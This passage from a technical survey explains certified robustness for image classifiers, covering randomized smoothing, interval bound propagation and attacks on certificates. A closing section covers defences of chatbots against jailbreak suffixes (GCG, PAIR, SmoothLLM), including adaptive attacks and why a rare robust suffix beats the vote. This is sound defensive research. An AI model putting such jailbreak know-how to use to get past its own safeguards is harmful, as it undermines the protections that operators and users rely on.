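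Φ(2.326 − ‖δ‖/0.5).

This share is 91% after a change of length 0.5 and 63% after a change of length 1. It falls to 50%, a tie, at 1.163. No base classifier with the same vote can lose its majority after a smaller change. The flat-border classifier loses its majority at 1.163, so proving a larger radius would require more information than the vote. With the same numbers, the earlier formula by Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of only about 0.28.

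Athalye and his co-authors broke randomized image filters by averaging over the randomness. Averaging doesn't defeat smoothing, because the smoothed classifier's answer is already an average over random noise. The proof holds even if an attacker estimates the vote perfectly and learns p_A and p_B.

Cohen and colleagues' version is attack-agnostic in two of the three senses. They trained the base classifier on images with random noise, without attack examples, and the guarantee covers every attack in a stated set. It is not agnostic about the form of the attack, because it assumes that the change to the image is small in Euclidean length.

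### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class, then on 100,000 new copies to count how often the classifier predicts that class. They use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A that is correct with 99.9% probability. They assume the worst about the other classes by setting p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

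Sampling reduces the certified radius only slightly when the vote is clear but not unanimous. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, that bound gives a radius of about 1.145, compared with 1.163 if p_A were known to be 0.99.

A unanimous vote shows the limits of sampling. If the true probability is p, the chance that n copies all agree is pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 0.001:

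p_A ≥ 0.001^(1/n).

For 100,000 copies the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81. The radius is therefore at most about 3.8σ, even for a base classifier that gives every image the same answer and so can't be fooled by any change. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. By the formula above, when the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies reduces this limit to one in a million at the same radius. That is a smaller increase than suggested by *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a method with no such uncertainty and argues that even a 0.1% risk makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it takes many more copies.

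Someone who needs an answer but no certificate can use far fewer copies. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, an answer from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. The classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, while the best published figure from Lecuyer and colleagues was 16%.

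Later researchers kept the proof and improved the base classifier. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. They searched for a small change to each training image that reduced the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies, then trained the base classifier on noisy versions of the altered image. A weak attack at this stage might leave the base classifier poorly trained, but the certificate would still be valid because it depends only on the final vote.

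Training on noisy images usually makes a classifier worse on clean ones. Denoised smoothing avoids some of that loss by cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. The proof holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser combined with a classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model and image classifier, without changing either, and certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5. Purifiers such as DiffPure also combine a diffusion model with a classifier, but they provide no certificate because they lack the vote and the statistical bound.

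Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model for only one step, starting from the timestep where the noise level matched σ. More steps produced sharper pictures but sometimes invented details that belonged to another class. The researchers suspect that similar invented details explain why their method does worse than older ones at large radii, where σ has to be high.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, worked on those errors. If ε is now the noise at standard scale and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the cleaned image is

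x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise stays in the image, multiplied by σ. One approach is to search for noise that the denoiser and classifier handle badly, then train the classifier on the results. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single network to recognise noisy images directly, so certification takes much less computation.

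The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images certified at each radius.

| Work | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 12 | 500 |
| Salman and colleagues | 56 | 43 | 20 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 13.1 | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0 | 51.2 | – | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 29 | 100 |

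Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but from only 100 images. The margin of error on their 74% is about nine percentage points either way, so it is not clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022.

Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the classifier. For their 2022 method, Carlini and colleagues used a large classifier that was 88.6% accurate on ordinary images. When Lei and colleagues repeated the method with a classifier that was 81.35% accurate, it certified 61.0% at radius 0.5. Their own network of the same size certified 62.6%, a slight improvement despite its lower place in the table. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used a smaller classifier, and the 2022 method certified 62% with it before any further training. Their gain from better training is therefore larger than it appears in the table.

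Each row in the table combines results from more than one classifier, because researchers report the best noise level for each radius. With σ = 0.25, the system by Carlini and colleagues classified 82.8% of unaltered images correctly and certified 71.1% at radius 0.5. It certified none at radius 1.0, because using 10,000 copies per image limits the radius to about 3.2σ, or 0.8. With σ = 1.0, it certified 13.1% of images at radius 3.0, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 60.0%. Anyone deploying such a system has to choose between small guarantees for many images and larger guarantees for fewer.

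### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

An attack can still show how cautious a certificate is. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that raised the classifier's average error over noisy copies. Salman and colleagues found that it was aiming at the wrong quantity. If F(x)_y is the probability that the base classifier assigns to the correct class, the two objectives are

old: E[−log F(x + δ + ε)_y]
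new: −log E[F(x + δ + ε)_y].

Suppose there are two noisy copies, and the base classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.001 on the second. The classifier already gets the second copy wrong, so reducing that probability further, to 0.0001, doesn't change the vote, but it raises the old objective from 3.5 to 4.7. The new objective stays at about 0.80, so the attacker has to target the first copy, which the classifier still gets right.

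When Salman and colleagues estimated the new objective from a single noisy copy, their attack was weaker than one that ignored the smoothing. It improved as they used more copies, up to 128. Against Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack narrowed but did not close the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

The certified accuracy of Salman and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 classifiers was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers under this attack. The first figure is a lower limit and the second an upper limit, so unlike a ranking of uncertified defences, this one cannot be reversed by any future attack within the certified radii, apart from the small sampling error.

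Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, tested smoothing with three black-box attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs. With up to 2,000 queries per image, the attacks needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radius. The attacks did worse when the defender used fewer noisy copies, because fewer copies make the answers near a border more random, which disrupts an attacker's search for the border without moving it. Much of the gap may therefore come from masking rather than from certificates understating robustness, and a stronger attack could reduce it.

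Maho and colleagues also point out that the proof applies to an ideal classifier with unlimited noisy copies, while a real one has to take a sample. This matters near the edge of the radius. In the worst case from the earlier example, a change of length 1.1 is inside the certified radius of 1.16 but leaves the correct class with only 55% of the vote. A simple majority of 100 copies would then be wrong about 13% of the time, so an attacker who could keep resubmitting the image would soon succeed.

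Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having their procedure abstain when the vote is close, which limits the chance of returning the wrong class to 0.1%. But an attacker who alters an image in this way could still usually stop the procedure from giving an answer. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

No published attack appears to have broken a correctly computed certificate inside its radius. The theorem makes such an attack impossible against the ideal classifier, so any success would have to come from sampling error or an implementation fault, such as rounding errors.

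### Distance and image size

Euclidean distance suits some attacks better than others. Many tests instead limit how much any single number in the image may change. If all d numbers change by t, the Euclidean length is t√d, so a certificate of radius R covers only

t = R/√d.

For CIFAR-10 photographs, √d is about 55. Salman and colleagues used this conversion to certify 68.2% of the photographs against changes of up to 2 brightness steps in every number, which required a Euclidean radius of 0.435. The RobustBench ranking allows changes of up to 8 steps, which would require a radius of 1.74. At about that radius, their best classifiers certified only 25%. The best classifier in the ranking classifies far more photographs correctly under attack at the 8-step limit, but without a proof. For ImageNet photographs, √d is about 388, so even a radius of 3 covers only about 2 steps.

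Several theorems suggest that a better choice of noise will not solve this problem. They use a family of distances,

‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

where p = 2 gives Euclidean distance and the limit p = ∞ gives the largest change to any one number. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for p > 2 and a wide class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). At p = ∞ this is 1/√d, the same loss as in the simple conversion.

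In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) asked how much noise is needed for a guarantee that holds for every base classifier. At p = ∞, where an attacker can change each of the image's d numbers by up to t, the standard deviation of the noise has to grow in proportion to t√d for nearly every number. For a change of 8 brightness steps on an ImageNet photograph, t√d is about 12 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The exact requirement also depends on how decisively the leading class wins, but Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will overwhelm the useful information in large enough images.

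*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a proof by Wu and colleagues that, for any symmetric noise, the Euclidean radius is less than 5/√d times a quantity that is roughly the length of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, this length grows in proportion to √d, so the limit is about 5σ whatever the size of the image. This is looser than the 3.8σ that 100,000 samples allow, so the Euclidean radius depends mainly on how much noise the classifier can tolerate.

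Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. Suppose a photograph's resolution doubles in each direction, and the classifier first averages each two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the defender can double σ without increasing the noise that remains after averaging. The certified Euclidean radius therefore doubles. But √d also doubles, so the higher resolution neither weakens nor strengthens the guarantee for each pixel value.

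Methods that use more information can get around these theorems. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar barrier, but only for methods that rely solely on the probability of a correct answer under noise. The flat-border classifier in Cohen and colleagues' proof is the worst case because only the vote is known about the real classifier. A further measurement, such as how quickly the vote changes near the image, could rule out that worst case and justify a larger radius. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that earlier work had already obtained larger radii this way.

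*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes two other approaches. One samples the classifier under an additional noise distribution, and the other reduces the number of dimensions, on the assumption that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. But it found little work on solving the problem compared with the amount of theory about it. Text needs a different measure of distance, because nobody can change a word by a small fraction.

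### The cost of a certificate

Certifying one image usually takes between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the base classifier, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). This is a serious obstacle for a car or robot that has to act immediately. The paper adds that a classifier trained without noise usually gets poor certificates, so smoothing is harder to add to an existing system than the theorem suggests.

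Adding diffusion models can make smoothing even slower. When Lei and colleagues timed several methods on one graphics processor, the 2022 method took 3 minutes 52 seconds per ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies. A version that ran more denoising steps and took repeated votes certified 64.6% of images at radius 0.5, but took over 52 minutes per image. Their network certified 62.6% in 6 seconds per image, so the denoiser accounted for much of the time.

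Lin and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by running the classifier once and estimating how noise would affect its output. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and claim that the formal guarantee still holds. But the estimate assumes the network responds linearly to noise, and the samples come from this approximation, so the statistical bound applies to the approximate vote rather than the real one. If the approximate vote is more one-sided than the real one, the certified radius will be too large.

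## Certified training and attacks outside the certificate

Smoothing needs thousands of runs to certify an image because it relies only on counts of the classifier's outputs. Certified training instead produces a network whose internal calculations are easy to check. A program can then prove that no permitted change to a given image alters its classification, without random noise or the risk of an unlucky sample. These proofs usually cover all changes of at most ε to each pixel value, the kind of limit RobustBench uses, so the permitted images form a box around the original.

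Adversarial training searches this box for the most damaging image, but the search can miss it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a network correctly classified a handwritten 8 even after the standard attack ran 200 steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify the digit as a 2. Certified training replaces the search with a bound that covers every image in the box.

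### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates how far each number inside the network can move when the image moves within its box. It describes the box by its centre μ and radius r. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b, which gives

μ′ = Wμ + b
r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no constant, and both its inputs are 1 but can change by up to 0.1. The new centre is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and the new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The minus sign disappears from the radius because an attacker can push the two inputs in opposite directions. Inputs of 1.1 and 0.9 give the maximum of 1.3.

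Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. IBP applies it to both ends of the range. A range from 0.7 to 1.3 stays the same, while one from −0.5 to 1.3 becomes 0 to 1.3. IBP continues layer by layer until it has a range for each class's score.

The range is exact for a single neuron but becomes too wide in later layers, because IBP ignores how neurons' outputs are related. If a later neuron subtracts one copy of the output above from another, the true result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) points out that this error grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

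An image gets a certificate if the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. Suppose the score for "cat", the correct class, lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the score for "dog" lies between 0.2 and 0.9. On the unaltered image the scores are 1.0 and 0.55, so the classifier is right. But the worst-case scores are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", so IBP cannot certify the image. Gowal and colleagues train on both sets of scores by minimising

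L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y),

where z is the ordinary scores, ẑ the worst-case scores, y the correct class and ℓ the usual cross-entropy error. In the example, the error is 0.49 for the ordinary scores and 0.80 for the worst-case ones, so with κ = ½ the loss is about 0.65. Training can reduce it by moving the two scores apart or by adjusting the weights so that the ranges narrow.

Calculating the ranges takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. But training on the full box from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with ordinary training (κ = 1 and ε = 0), then slowly lower κ and enlarge the box. IBP's ranges are usually far too wide on an ordinary network, but they are close to the true ranges on a network trained this way. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, this training raised the best certified accuracy from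 21.8% to 32.0%.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse classifiers

Other methods keep track of some of the connections that IBP ignores. Their bounds are tighter, so they certify more images when applied to an ordinary network, but training with them can, surprisingly, give lower certified accuracy than training with IBP. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of bound by training the same network on handwritten digits with each. IBP gave 86.8% certified accuracy. hBox, whose bounds are provably tighter than IBP's, gave 83.7%, and CROWN, the tightest of the methods compared, gave 70.2%.

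Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training always found the best possible weights, a provably tighter bound could never do worse. So when tighter bounds do give worse results, the cause must be the search for weights, which follows the slope of the loss. Some tighter bounds make the loss jump. CROWN, for example, puts a straight line below each ReLU and chooses that line by comparing the two ends of the neuron's input range. If the range is −1.01 to 1, the line is flat at 0, so the lower limit on the output is 0. If a tiny change in the weights makes the range −0.99 to 1, CROWN uses a sloping line instead, and the lower limit drops to −0.99. The slope of the loss just before the jump contains no information about it.

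DeepZ, another tight method, has no such jumps, but its loss depends on the weights in a more complicated way, which also makes training harder. When Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair these faults, fixing one often made another worse. The faults hinder a developer's training much as gradient masking hinders an attacker's search, because both rely on useful gradients.

### Combining bounds with search

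IBP's wide ranges still have a cost, because training penalises the network for outcomes that no permitted change can produce. Newer methods reduce this penalty by mixing IBP with adversarial training. SABR first searches for a damaging image, then applies IBP to a smaller box around that image, inside the full one. If the smaller box has a tenth of the radius, the neuron in the earlier example has an output radius of 0.03 instead of 0.3. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and a search for the rest, so that an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel out. MTL-IBP simply combines the two losses:

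L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP.

These losses can all be lower than the true worst case, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The final certificates are still valid because a separate program, called a verifier, checks the full box after training. It splits the problem into cases, such as whether a certain neuron is on or off, and calculates tight bounds for each. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the network's size. Researchers therefore stop the verifier after a set time, often 1,000 seconds per image, and count an unfinished proof as a failure.

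The setting α trades accuracy against how much can be proved about the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) varied the equivalent setting in its own method. Giving IBP less weight raised both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply as the network became harder to verify, even though it was also becoming harder to attack.

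The latest methods use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which uses IBP to train a second network while also teaching it to imitate the teacher's internal representation of each image. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the network to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead. The teachers are almost impossible to certify. De Palma ran the verifier on 500 photographs and could certify only 1.2% of them for changes of up to 2 brightness steps, and none for changes of up to 8.

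Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist under the same conditions. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 3.5 points higher on average, while CC-Dist's ordinary accuracy was 1.7 points higher. The comparison probably exaggerates AD-CERT's advantage because it used AD-CERT's settings for both methods. CC-Dist certified only 59.8% of photographs at 2 steps, compared with 64.4% in De Palma's own tests. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

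### Accuracy with and without proof

The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 photographs when each pixel value can change by up to 2 or 8 brightness steps. Mao and colleagues retuned IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP to make the comparison fairer. All the rows except SortNet and the last use the same type of seven-layer network.

| Method | Ordinary (2) | Under attack (2) | Certified (2) | Ordinary (8) | Under attack (8) | Certified (8) |
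|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 36.0 | 35.4 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | – | 56.9 | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
| Adversarial training | 89.2 | 72.4 | about 0 | 79.0 | 42.5 | about 0 |
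| Best classifier on RobustBench | – | – | – | 93.7 | 73.7 | – |

At 8 steps, AD-CERT's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%, so a better verifier could add less than a point. The low figure is therefore due to a weak classifier and not a weak proof. For the adversarially trained network of the same type, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 42.5%. Although nobody has proved it, the figure is probably near the top of that range, because adversarial training has held up well in re-tests.

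Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs even more. The same type of network classifies 91.3% of them correctly when trained without a defence, whereas every certified network in the table classifies only about half correctly at 8 steps. The best classifier on RobustBench is much further ahead, but giving up proof doesn't explain all of that lead. The classifier is also a far larger network, and its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images.

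RobustBench also lists one classifier from certified training, published in 2020 by the researchers behind CROWN-IBP, a method that combines IBP with CROWN. It ranks 92nd of 98, with 32.6% accuracy under attack and 32.2% certified accuracy. The ranking does not take the certificate into account. The classifier's ordinary accuracy is 44.7%, which is 54.8 points below that of the best undefended classifier and the largest gap in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison.

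Certified training does better than smoothing against the larger changes. The smoothed classifiers of Salman and colleagues certified slightly more photographs at 2 steps than any method in the table, but only about 25% at 8 steps. A network from certified training also classifies an image in one run, though the verifier may take several minutes to certify it.

Leaving aside SortNet, certified accuracy at 8 steps has risen by less than four points since 2018. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that even this small gain overstates the advantage of newer methods. Researchers usually report one setting per method, so a ranking can depend on which balance of ordinary and certified accuracy they chose. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched automatically for the best certified accuracy each method could reach at many levels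 of ordinary accuracy. At 8 steps, all the methods performed about equally well, and IBP and CROWN-IBP were the best choices for higher ordinary accuracy. At 2 steps, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly better than the older methods.

They also found that many researchers, including Mao and colleagues, tune these methods on the same images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods on separate images, every method did worse. The certificates for the test images remain valid, but the reported percentages probably overstate how well the methods would do on new images.

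SortNet suggests that a different type of network might help. By design, none of its scores can change by more than the largest change to any number in the image. If the highest score leads by more than twice the permitted change, no permitted attack can change which score is highest. De Palma suspects that networks built from ReLUs have a fundamental limit at 8 steps, although nobody has shown this for the networks in the table.

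A perfect score at 8 steps might not be desirable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading classifier on RobustBench, reports a small study in which people identified only about 90% of attacked photographs correctly. In most of the other cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. A classifier certified on those pictures would be guaranteed to give the wrong answer. The limit therefore permits some changes that alter what a picture shows, and attackers can also get around it with changes that are larger but harder to notice.

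### False reassurance from a valid certificate

A certificate doesn't prove that the classifier's answer is right. Researchers measuring certified accuracy know the correct labels and count only the images that the classifier gets right. A user sees only the answer and the certificate, and may take a large certified radius as a sign that nobody has tampered with the image.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made images that exploit this. Their method, the Shadow Attack, adds smooth light and dark patches that look like natural shading. For an image x and a wrong class ȳ, it looks for the change δ that minimises

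ℓ(x + δ, ȳ) + λ₁ C(δ) + λ₂ TV(δ) + λ₃ D(δ).

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. C penalises large overall changes in colour, TV penalises sharp edges in the added pattern, and D penalises differences between the pattern's red, green and blue parts. Nothing directly limits the Euclidean length of the change, which can be far greater than the certified radius.

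The attack on smoothing averages the first term over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that nearly all of them are classified as the wrong class. The classifier then certifies this wrong answer over a large region. The certificate is still true, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. If the classifier labels the original image correctly, the original must lie outside the certified region around the altered one, because the two get different answers.

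The table gives the average certified radius for natural images and for images altered by the attack.

| Images | Noise level σ | Natural | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The attack found a misclassified altered version of every natural image for which the classifier gave an answer. When restricted to grey shading, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, rejecting images with small certificates would not help, since it would remove more natural images than altered ones. On ImageNet, the altered images had noticeably smaller certificates than the natural ones at the two higher noise levels, so Ghiasi and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the false certificates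 as larger on average. But they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, and a fuller search might have found larger certificates.

The theorem and the code both worked here. The weakness is the set of attacks the certificate covers, because a limit on Euclidean length excludes large changes that people hardly notice. Ghiasi and colleagues also produced such images for a classifier trained with CROWN-IBP, whose certificates instead limit the change to each pixel value. Under the usual rules for threat models, neither result breaks the defence as its designers stated it. But a real attacker only needs to avoid detection and doesn't have to keep changes small in the way the designers chose.

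Certificates can also help an attacker who does want to keep the change small. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker knows that any smaller change will fail and can start searching at that distance. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses certificates in its search, which found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the typical size of the change by more than 10%. A service that reports certified radii to its users can therefore help attackers find smaller successful changes, although these still lie outside the certificate.

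### Rounding errors

Certificates can also be false, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer kept only three decimal places, and the true distance from an image to the border between two classes was 0.6666…. The computer would record a certified radius of 0.667, so a change of size 0.667 could cross the border and still count as safe.

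Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, designed an attack that looks for such cases. They began with linear classifiers, which label an image according to whether w · x + b is positive or negative. The exact certified radius is

R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

the distance from x to the border. The attacker moves the image straight towards the border by the recorded radius, then tries many slightly different changes that the computer can represent and that it still measures as no longer than that radius. Ordinary attacks rarely find these cases, because the gap may only appear in the 13th decimal place and the gradient doesn't point to it. Networks with ReLUs behave like linear classifiers over small regions, so the attacker can use the same method on them, recalculating the direction as the image moves.

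The attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs to randomly generated linear classifiers, up to 23% of those to a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% of those to a neural network. Each figure should be zero. The network's certificates came from a verifier by Wang and colleagues that is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool Melis and colleagues used to check AD-CERT. The result doesn't mean that 15% of published certificates are false, because the attack chooses radii very close to the border, whereas a benchmark uses one fixed radius, which is probably not that close to the border for most images.

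Part of the attack's success also came from rounding when the length of the change was measured. When Jin and colleagues used an upper limit on the true length instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero. Earlier work by Jia and Rinard and by Zombori and colleagues had also found violations of verified robustness, but Jin and colleagues note that it relied on specially made models or inputs. Their attack works on unmodified models and inputs.

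The errors in these tests ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 1,000, depending on the number of inputs and calculations. An error of 10⁻¹³ makes little practical difference, since an attacker who can make a change of length R can nearly always make one a trillionth longer. But because errors can be much larger, subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable. Jin and colleagues found cases where the attack still worked after they had subtracted 0.1.

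They propose a repair based on interval arithmetic. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for every number in the calculation, always rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, and reports the lower limit on the radius. This method is similar to IBP, but it tracks the effect of rounding instead of an attacker's changes. Because the fault is in the implementation, it can be fixed without changing the theorem or the classifier.

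### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also poison the training data, before there is a classifier to certify. Mehra and colleagues showed that this can shrink the resulting classifier's certified radii. With smoothing, the radius depends on the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label. Suppose 99% of a photograph's noisy copies are labelled correctly after clean training, but only 90% after poisoned training. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 1.16 to 0.64. The poisoned classifier still labels the photograph correctly, but a change of length 0.8, which could not have fooled the clean classifier, might fool it.

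Both certificates in this example are true, because each describes the classifier the developer trained. The attack set again leaves a gap, because it covers changes to the image being classified but not to the training images. Certified training is in principle open to the same problem, because the width of IBP's ranges depends on weights learned from the data.

A developer might notice the damage by measuring certified accuracy on trusted images. But this requires knowing what figure to expect from clean data, and an average over all classes could hide a large loss in one. Ruling out this kind of attack by proof would require a certificate that also covers changes to the training data.

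## Proofs for text prompts and training data

To certify the answer to a text prompt, a designer must first decide which prompts count as altered versions of one another. For images, a distance in pixel values works because small changes leave the subject recognisable. Counting changed words works less well for text, because one changed word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that jailbreakers also have no reason to keep their changes small. The text they add only has to make the chatbot comply, and it can be longer than the request. A text certificate therefore needs some other limit on the attack.

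### SmoothLLM and its vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of the characters in GCG's gibberish suffixes could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the chatbot's answers. A judge program decides which answers are jailbroken. SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken answers if they make up more than half of the total, and otherwise returns one of the others.

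The guarantee assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails once k or more of its characters have changed. If each of N copies breaks the attack with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, five or more copies break the attack 99% of the time. With α = 0.1, this happens less than 1% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single altered copy, which would stop the attack 10% of the time.

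This guarantee is much weaker than the one from image smoothing. Cohen and colleagues measure the vote on each image, whereas Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is fragile and work out only what the vote adds. A developer doesn't know whether a new prompt contains a k-unstable suffix. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and use the result mainly to choose the number of copies and the share of characters to change.

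In tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, on Vicuna and GPT-4. The SmoothLLM paper also tests an adaptive version of GCG. SmoothLLM's random character changes have no gradient, so this attack optimises suffixes against a differentiable substitute that adds noise to the tokens. Against SmoothLLM itself, those suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, since the suffixes may have failed only because the substitute differs from the real defence.

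SmoothLLM also makes models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Replacing the strict assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that real attacks are not k-unstable. They changed different numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR prompts and measured how often the attacks still worked on two small chatbots. The success rate fell gradually and did not drop to zero at any particular k. For GCG on Llama 2, with characters replaced at random, it was roughly

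0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume only that an attack survives k or more character changes to its suffix with probability at most ε. In their worked example, a developer accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve of attack success against k falls to that level at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 of the 240. At least six changes fall in the suffix 98% of the time, so the attack fails on any one changed copy of the prompt with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. They recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee, but their formula gives more than 99.99% for ten copies.

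That figure is too optimistic, because the formula treats the copies as independent trials with the same chance of success, while the estimate of ε is an average over many suffixes. Suppose one suffix in 20 survives every change and the others survive none. The average is still 5%, but that one suffix gets past the vote every time, however many copies the defender makes, so an attacker only has to find it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, and they acknowledge that their curves may not hold for other attacks or models.

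Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a condition for any defence that alters copies and takes a vote. To succeed with probability 1 − ε, it is enough that

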